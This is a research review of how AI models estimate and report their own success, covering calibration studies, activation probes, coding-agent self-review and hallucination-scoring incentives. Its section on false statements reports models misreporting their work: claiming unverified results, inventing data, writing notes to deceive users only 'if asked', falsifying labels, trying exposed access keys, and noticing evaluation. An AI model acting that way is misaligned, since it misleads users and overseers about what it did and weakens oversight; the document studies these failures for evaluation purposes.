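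This selection doesn't excuse the forecasts. If the model were perfectly calibrated, 60% of the conjectures it rated at 60% would turn out to be solvable, even on a list it had picked. But because of the selection, the results don't support a conclusion about open problems in general. The experiment contains no forecasts below 50%, so it can't show whether the model would be right to call a problem hopeless. The amount of work on each conjecture also wasn't fixed in advance, so 10% isn't the success rate for any particular amount of effort.

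In three weeks, the model solved nine problems that specialists had left open. Khaitan and colleagues checked all nine solutions with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. Solving hard problems and predicting which ones it can solve are separate abilities, so falling short of the 54 expected successes does not show that the model is bad at research mathematics. The nine solutions are also no reason to trust its next forecast of 80%.

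### Small and large models at the command line

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared one large model with two small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer's terminal to configure software, repair programs or process data. Each model read the instructions, without seeing the computer it would be working on, and gave only a number for its probability of success. It did this five times per task, and the average was its forecast.

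Suvarna and colleagues then had every model attempt each task up to 32 times, so they could compare each forecast with the model's success rate on that task. Most studies compare each forecast with only one attempt.

| Model | Success rate, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success rate, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (large) | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
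| Tmax-9B (small) | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models were overconfident on both benchmarks, and the small ones were more overconfident. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate gives average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80% on TBLite, the easier benchmark. These forecasts span nine points, while the success rates span 31, so the small models are more overconfident mostly because they fail more often but forecast nearly the same success rate.

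On one task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was closer on another task, where it forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts (3%). GLM-5.2 forecast 96% on that task and succeeded 29 times (91%).

All the models lowered their forecasts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the tasks were harder for them. But their forecasts fell less than their success rates, which added two or three points to their overconfidence.

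GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40 (lower is better). Much of the large model's advantage comes from succeeding more often. If it had forecast its overall success rate, 73%, for every task, it would have scored about 0.20, slightly better than it did. By the same calculation, either small model could have scored about 0.25. Anyone who knew only a model's overall success rate could therefore have forecast its results better than the model did.

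### Rating a skill from a description

People choosing a tool often want to know how well it would do a kind of work rather than a single task. A hospital might ask whether a model would be good at predicting which patients will return within a month. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models questions like this. They collected 31 tables of data, including medical records, surveys and flight schedules, with a yes-or-no outcome to predict for each row.

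The models first read a description of the table and the outcome, then rated their own skill as a score from 1 to 5, as a decimal between 0 and 1, and as a prediction of the AUROC they would achieve. AUROC measures how well a model ranks the rows, for example by assigning a higher predicted risk to patients who have diabetes than to those who don't.

For GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the ratings were unrelated to performance. The ratings from GPT-4o, the strongest of the four, were somewhat related to its performance. Ren and colleagues found a better predictor that doesn't require asking the model about itself. They ran the model on the rows, without using the correct answers, and measured how widely its predicted risks were spread. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance between tables for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama, probably because a model that gives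 nearly every patient the same risk has detected little in the data that distinguishes them.

Ren and colleagues also found that a claim like "good with medical data" is too broad. They had GPT-4o-mini predict other columns of the same tables, and only 19% of the variation in its performance lay between tables. The other 81% lay between columns of the same table, so success on one column did little to predict success on another. Part of the variation within tables arose because some columns are hard for anybody to predict. When the researchers allowed for that by comparing the model with a conventional statistical program trained on the correct answers, the share between tables rose to 53%. The model did have stronger and weaker subjects, but a user who saw only its raw performance would have struggled to notice them.

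These are old models, and given the difference between GPT-4o and the other three, current ones might rate themselves better. The finding about columns also matters for users, because a person who has tested a system on one outcome may be just as wrong as the models about the next.

### Probes of internal activity

A poor forecast could mean that the model has no information about its chances, or that it has some but its forecast doesn't reflect it. Researchers can test which is true with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They train it on questions for which they know whether the model answered correctly.

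Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They had a model read a question and recorded its activations at the last word, before it had written anything. Then they let it answer and marked the result. After thousands of questions, they averaged the activations for the questions it got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. The line from the "wrong" average to the "right" average gives a direction, and the probe measures how far along it a new question falls:

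score = (h − m) · w / |w|

In this formula, h is the list of activations for the new question, w is the "right" average minus the "wrong" average, and m is the point halfway between the two averages. A positive score means the activations lie on the side of the questions the model tends to get right. The score isn't a probability, but it can rank questions, so AUROC can be used to evaluate it.

The probe was trained on trivia questions, and 160 of them were enough for it to work fairly well. It also worked on questions about which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and who won an Olympic event. It ranked these questions better than the model's own stated forecasts did. It also did better on them than classifiers that saw only the question text, so it was using more than the wording. On the original trivia, though, a text-only classifier did slightly better than the probe,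 which suggests that much of what makes a trivia question hard is visible in its text.

What the probe found on factual questions did not carry over to mathematical reasoning, and its ranking on word problems was close to chance. On factual questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models tended to answer "I don't know" when the probe's score was low, so the models' answers do reflect some of the information the probe detects.

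Kale compared probes with stated forecasts on the same test questions in five open models. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.11 on factual questions, 0.09 on logic and 0.05 on mathematics. Their expected calibration error was lower by 0.18, 0.20 and 0.01 respectively. So these models contained information about their chances of success that was missing from their stated forecasts.

The comparison isn't quite even, because each probe was trained on about a thousand marked answers, while the model received no feedback before giving its forecast. Training on a model's failure rate will make a probe's probabilities more realistic, even if the model contains no hidden estimate of its own success. The probes' higher AUROC is harder to explain this way, because the overall failure rate doesn't help to rank the questions.

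Another doubt is that a probe might detect only how hard a question is for people and models in general, and nothing specific to the model being probed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) could distinguish general difficulty from difficulty for the model because they had about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. They trained some probes to predict these ratings and others to predict how often the model itself would succeed.

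Probes on the model's activations predicted the students' difficulty ratings much more accurately than the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. But the probe for the model's own success predicted which problems the model would fail better than the students' ratings did. The activations therefore contain some information about which problems this model tends to fail, though less than about which problems people find hard. This is consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's suggestion that a model has information about the current prompt even though it lacks a record of its success rates.

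Longer reasoning weakened the signal. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics with three amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning | Problems solved | AUROC of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 |

One plausible cause is that if a model goes on to write pages of working, the outcome isn't yet determined when it finishes reading the question. After the probe takes its reading, the model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Some of the information was still there, however, since a more flexible probe, which can detect patterns that don't lie along a single line, reached 0.76 at the highest setting. If the same holds for larger reasoning models, success on a long piece of work will be hard to forecast in advance, both for probes and for the models themselves.

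Even an imperfect probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to decide which of several models should receive each problem, reserving the expensive models for problems likely to need them. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. The method requires access to the activations, which developers of closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 don't give to customers. Customers who want a forecast from one of those models have to ask it in words.

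## Reports on work in progress and finished work

In the experiments so far, doing a task improved some models' estimates of their own success a little, but left others as poor as before or made them worse. Estimates made after the work ought to be better, because by then the agent has read the code, seen error messages and produced a result it can inspect.

### Estimates before and after a coding task

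In February 2026 Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's tasks require substantial changes to existing software, averaging 107 lines across four files. Each model attempted every task in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

The estimates came from separate agents built on the same model as the agent doing the work. The agents asked afterwards could explore the code after the finished patch (the set of changes to the program) had been applied. Neither these agents nor those asked beforehand could run anything, because test results might have given away the answer. The estimates are therefore judgments about another agent's work, and an agent that had done the work itself and could run tests might judge it better.

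| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The average estimates were all far too high. Seeing the finished patch barely changed them for GPT and Claude. Gemini's fell by 22 points, but it had started at 99%, so high that its estimates could hardly differ between tasks. The Brier scores for the estimates made after seeing the patch were 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude, all worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

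The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

More surprisingly, the agents that had seen the patch ranked the tasks slightly worse than those that had not. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. These differences are well within the margin of error. Claude's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it, because 100 tasks with 27 successes are too few to measure ranking ability precisely.

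It is safest to conclude that reading the finished patch brought no detectable improvement. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that results fell for all three models, but if each had been equally likely to rise or fall, all three would have fallen one time in eight. The models also attempted the same tasks, so they don't count as three separate experiments.

### Why a finished patch can mislead

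One task was to add a new option to the dark mode of qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent gave a 45% chance of success. It said the biggest risk was having to know, without a reference, the exact setting expected by Chromium, the underlying browser software. The agent that saw the finished patch gave 82%, but the patch failed. That agent had noted that the patch added the new value and handled different versions of the software, and that the "logic seems sound".

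Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a patch leads the reviewer to focus on whether the code looks plausible instead of on what makes the task hard. Another likely cause is that the reviewer and the author have the same gaps in knowledge. If a model doesn't know the right name for a setting, it will write a wrong one that looks plausible and can fit neatly with the surrounding code, and a reviewer built on the same model has no better way to spot the error.

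### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the agent to find problems in the patch, rather than asking it whether the patch was correct. They asked for an estimate only after it had looked for problems. This review took an average of 23 steps per task instead of 13 and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23. The average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points. The share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% under ordinary review to 45%.

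A patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how the instruction can help. The patch added one line to make a missing identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success because the line matched the way the program handled other identifiers. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the identifier before it reached the user, so it gave the patch a 25% chance.

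Lower estimates don't prove better judgement, since subtracting 12 points from every estimate would reduce overconfidence without improving the ranking. To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
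|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad patches alike, so the longer review gave the user no new information. Statistically correcting the ordinary estimates gave better-calibrated figures. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for the failed patches, as a useful review should, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the benefit needs to be confirmed on more tasks.

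Telling the reviewer to look for bugs doesn't always work, even when there is a bug to find. For another patch that failed, a repair to a login service, the estimated chance of success was 72% before the attempt, 78% during it and 92% afterwards. The reviewer looking for bugs raised some minor concerns but still gave the patch an 85% chance.

A less demanding precaution is to take the lower of the estimates made before and after the work. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but worked slightly less well than the bug-finding review for both.

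Asking several models adds less protection than one might expect, because optimistic models will often agree simply because they are all optimistic. Before the attempts, all three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. With the bug-finding review, they agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

### Do models favour their own work?

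A model that reviews its own work may favour it. Kaddour and colleagues tested for this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own.

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also worked more often on the full set of 100 tasks, so both reviewers' scores may reflect better code rather than bias.

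Kaddour and colleagues cite two studies that do point to a real bias. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise and favour their own writing, and a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that they can favour their own answer even when it is objectively worse. Such a bias would be a good reason not to let a model choose between its own draft and someone else's. But it can't account for most of the overconfidence on the coding tasks, because GPT and Gemini also judged each other's work much too favourably.

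### Doubts during the work

If an agent could tell partway through an attempt that it was failing, a user could stop it early instead of wasting the remaining steps. Kaddour and colleagues therefore asked for estimates after a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps in each attempt.

| Model | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
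| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Confidence dropped during the work in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. This brought the average estimates closer to the real success rates, though Claude's ended up too low. The drops were mostly useless for finding failures, because the estimates for attempts that would succeed and those that would fail fell together and stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points), so a user who cancelled attempts when Claude's estimate dropped would have been at least as likely to cancel a good one as a bad one.

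Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the second and third, although its estimates were still 45 points too high at the end.

The reviewers' confidence returned once the patch was complete. Claude's average estimate rose from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61% for the finished patch. The last quarter of the work probably didn't change the true odds that much. More likely, the estimate rose because half-changed files look messy, while a finished patch looks like a solution whether or not it works.

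Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern in their third experiment. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every tool call, the model estimated its probability of succeeding before the calls ran out. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked on a task, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gathered more information about each task.

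In the early steps, the Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they would go on to solve than on tasks they would fail, which improved their ranking of the tasks. But their confidence also kept rising on the tasks they would fail, and the ranking eventually became worse than it had been at the first step. Several Sonnet models ranked the tasks better again when asked to reflect on the answer they had submitted.

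Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off) were significantly better at ranking the tasks after finishing than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better, since their training might have taught them to notice when they were on the wrong track.

Confidence fell during the work in one experiment and rose in the other. The most likely reason is that the researchers put different questions to different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work whether it would eventually succeed. It could see a growing list of things it had done and still had steps left to fix any problem. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observing agent to evaluate the attempt so far. Their prompt mentioned signs of confusion, which an unfinished attempt usually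 contains. The models and tasks also differed. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by showing the same partial attempts to both kinds of agent.

Unjustified confidence can waste hours on longer tasks. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5 the code and data from five prize-winning or highlighted AI papers, but not the method each paper had introduced. The agent had to invent its own method and beat the existing ones. It managed this in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its recurring failures included overconfidence in weak hypotheses, impatience and poor use of time.

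The agent could run the scoring program at any time, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. In its one success, it beat the method in the original paper, so a user can't assume that an agent's confidence in an unusual idea is always misplaced.

### How people and chatbots revise their estimates

People are overconfident too, but their estimates of their own performance tend to become more accurate after they finish a task. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel gives further results from the 2025 study by Trent Cash and colleagues. People and four chatbots answered trivia questions, identified hand-drawn pictures, and predicted football results and Academy Award winners. They estimated their scores both beforehand and afterwards.

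Both the people and the chatbots started out too confident. Cash said a typical person might expect 18 correct answers, get 15, and afterwards guess about 16. The chatbots didn't correct their estimates in this way and, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 drawings, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated more than 14.

People doing a quiz can notice that they hesitated, or that they had no idea what a drawing showed, and lower their estimate. The chatbots apparently had no comparable signal, or did not use it. They did have a list of answers, all written with the same fluency, which put them in a similar position to the agent reviewing a plausible patch.

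The data came from successive chatbot versions over two years, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one release. But all of those versions are now old. Gemini did by far the worst on the drawings, while ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 of the 20 on average, about as many as the human participants.

### False statements about what was done

An agent that gives a broken patch an 82% chance of working has misjudged its work. If an agent says it ran tests that it never ran, it has misreported what it did, and a reviewer can catch this by checking a log of its actions, however hard the task was.

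The GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's document about the model's safety tests, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a false statement about its own work on a research draft inside OpenAI. The model changed the draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, it found that the script had assigned the expected value and that the integral had never produced it. An automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, judged that the model had known the statement was untrue. Without that reasoning, the statement could have looked like a careless mistake.

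*‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the six reports that OpenAI published in September 2026 on misbehaviour by its models. In one, a research model could not get government figures on residents' incomes. It tried to register on a county website with a throwaway email address and then to use an access key that someone had left exposed. When both failed, it made up plausible numbers.

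Another model found data about a lake but had no web page to cite, so it tried to upload the data and cite its own upload. The figures may have been correct, but the citation would have misled a reader about where they came from.

The report that gives Pearl's article its title is about the notes that models write to themselves. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work so that a later instance can continue it. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of these summaries contained instructions to deceive the user. In one case the user needed historical information that wasn't available, and the summary included instructions to invent it and be "transparent only if asked".

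Summaries like these could make false reports harder to trace. If a summary presented invented figures as real, the instance that wrote the final report might have no other record of the work and would repeat them without any evidence that they were invented. A user who wants to verify a long task therefore needs the original log as well as the agent's summary.

These cases don't show how often such statements occur. To estimate rates, OpenAI takes past conversations, has a new model write the next reply, and uses another model to label any misconduct. OpenAI estimated this way that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5 did. The figure is approximate. When OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the estimated rates typically differed from those in real use by a factor of 1.5.

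As a coding agent inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol committed serious misconduct more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, and suspects that part of the cause is the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. An agent that keeps working on a task it can't complete may eventually report success anyway.

GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in direct tests. One test used coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final reports, including false claims about what the model had done or checked, which tools it had, and whether it was still working in the background. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. In another test, the models received a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was broken. GPT-5.6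 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra.

OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products include, so neither gives a rate for ordinary use. The simulation of its internal coding work is closer to ordinary use. On 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged less serious misconduct in 13.6% of Astra's replies and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The flags also cover faults other than overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, so the share of false reports must be smaller.

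Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also tested Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or failed to correct it, so asking an agent whether its report is true is not a reliable check.

Apollo does not treat the low rate as strong evidence that Astra behaves well. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and in 41% to 51% of samples Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought reveals misconduct less often than that of earlier models. This will make deliberate false reports harder to tell from honest mistakes, even if both become rarer.

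### The confidence of human supervisors

If an agent can't reliably judge or describe its own work, the person supervising it has to do so. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. For two tasks the agent's code was correct, for two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and for two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

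In one task with a silent defect, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds when totaling a customer's charges, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round of tasks was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a manager who knew only these ratings could hardly have told the sound programs from the defective ones.

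The time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they didn't. Some of that gap must be time spent repairing defects after finding them, so taking longer doesn't necessarily mean that participants worked more carefully.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

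A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a task with failed checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This result is tentative because the second group had only six people and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%.

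Participants saw how their first three programs had done before starting the next three. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, and more of their checks targeted the actual requirements. Yet they were almost as confident as before in the defective programs they let through, averaging 3.94 out of 5.

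## Confidence in single answers, and confident wrong answers

Most questions people ask a chatbot need one answer, and the user often has little to judge it by except how sure the model sounds. The model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities, the numbers it computes for each possible next word or piece of a word.

If a question offers four answers labelled A to D, a model might give "B" a probability of 0.7 and divide the rest among the other letters. Anyone who can see these token probabilities can treat 0.7 as the model's confidence in B. But when asked how sure it is, the model may write "95%", because nothing copies the 0.7 into its reply.

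A token probability also applies to only one wording of an answer. Asked to name the first American president, a model might give "Washington" a probability of 0.5 and "George Washington" 0.4. It has put 90% on the same man, but either figure alone understates this. In reasoning models, the probability can instead be too high. The model's working usually contains the answer before the model writes it as the final answer, so the final token can have a probability close to 1 even if the working is wrong.

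Different ways of measuring internal confidence can also give different results. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, at each step of its reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, token probabilities alone gave an average of 0.61, and combining them with the model's activations gave 0.82. A third method, which had the model rewrite each step ten times and counted how often the new version agreed with the old, gave 0.70. All three methods are supposed to measure the same thing. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly, though confidence in a step needn't match accuracy on the whole question.

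### What Anthropic found in 2022

The idea that models know what they know comes in large part from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The team, at Anthropic, worked mainly with models that had only been pre-trained, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But it got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely.

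They then had models judge their own answers. A model answered a question, saw its answer again with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the researchers took the token probability of "(A)" as its confidence. Without examples in the prompt, this figure was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably accurate. Showing the model several of its own attempts also helped. For instance, before judging whether "James Monroe" was the third American president, the model saw five attempts, two of which gave the right answer, Thomas Jefferson. Showing attempts helped less with long answers, such as computer programs.

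Kadavath and colleagues gave models an extra output and trained them to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. The researchers sampled 30 answers per question, so a question with 20 correct answers counted as two-thirds known. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
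|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model trained only on trivia could still rank the other tasks better than chance, but its probabilities for them were often badly wrong, and mostly too low.

The good results in this work came from token probabilities and a specially trained output, neither of which appears in a chat window. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and set the idea aside. The results therefore don't show that a chatbot can tell people how sure it is, though the work is often cited as evidence that it can.

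Post-training is another reason for caution. In a quick test of models trained on human preferences, Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities had become far too extreme. They could largely repair this with one adjustment, called temperature, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one:

adjusted p = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

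They used T = 2.5, which changes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options to 0.76 and 0.24. The preferred option stays the same, but the model no longer looks nearly certain. OpenAI saw a similar change in GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good outputs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes the calibration charts.

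### Why training can reward guessing

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain in two stages why models hallucinate.

In pre-training, the first stage, a model can learn to write only true statements if it can tell them from false ones, at least implicitly. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a pre-trained model's probabilities are calibrated, its rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate on that true-or-false problem. A model makes few spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns it can learn, but it has no pattern from which to work out a birthday it has never seen.

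The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit doesn't apply to every system, since a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates.

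Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases, but the usual way of scoring answers favors guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. The expected score from answering is

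p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and not answering earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). This is above zero only when p > t, so the model should answer only then. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
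|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| Abstains | 0 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67%. The later version in *Nature* has the correct figure of 3.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of how this affects rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

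They also tested a simple precaution on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy for all four, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who compared only accuracy scores would have rejected the precaution.

Guessing raises a model's expected score under this scoring, but that doesn't prove the scoring is why models guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose their data and methods by benchmark scores, which is a plausible but indirect way for the scoring to encourage guessing. Reinforcement learning that gives a reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise would encourage it more directly, because the same arithmetic then applies during training. Developers can resist this pressure, as GPT-5-mini's developer did by producing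 a model that often abstains even though this lowers its accuracy.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains false certainty. If a benchmark scores only the answer and records confidence separately, a model could add "20% sure" to a guess without changing its score. This scoring doesn't penalize the model for admitting doubt, but it doesn't correct inflated confidence either. Some newer training methods reward accurate stated confidence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty won't be enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses.

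### Stated confidence on difficult questions

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests only stated confidence. It gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The models had to choose one of four options and state the probability that it was right.

The questions come in four groups of 50. The first group describes physical situations, such as someone turning a mug upside down on a table when it has a marble inside and a hole in the bottom. The second requires exact arithmetic, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456. The square root of 867 is 29.4448…, so the digit is 4, but anyone who rounds to three places first will use 5. The third asks for particular words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The last asks for details that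 only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

A model that picked options at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, with most of its stated probabilities either near 25% or above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103.

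ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 82.7% correct, was not the best calibrated. With equal scores to three decimal places, that is really a tie. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four groups of questions.

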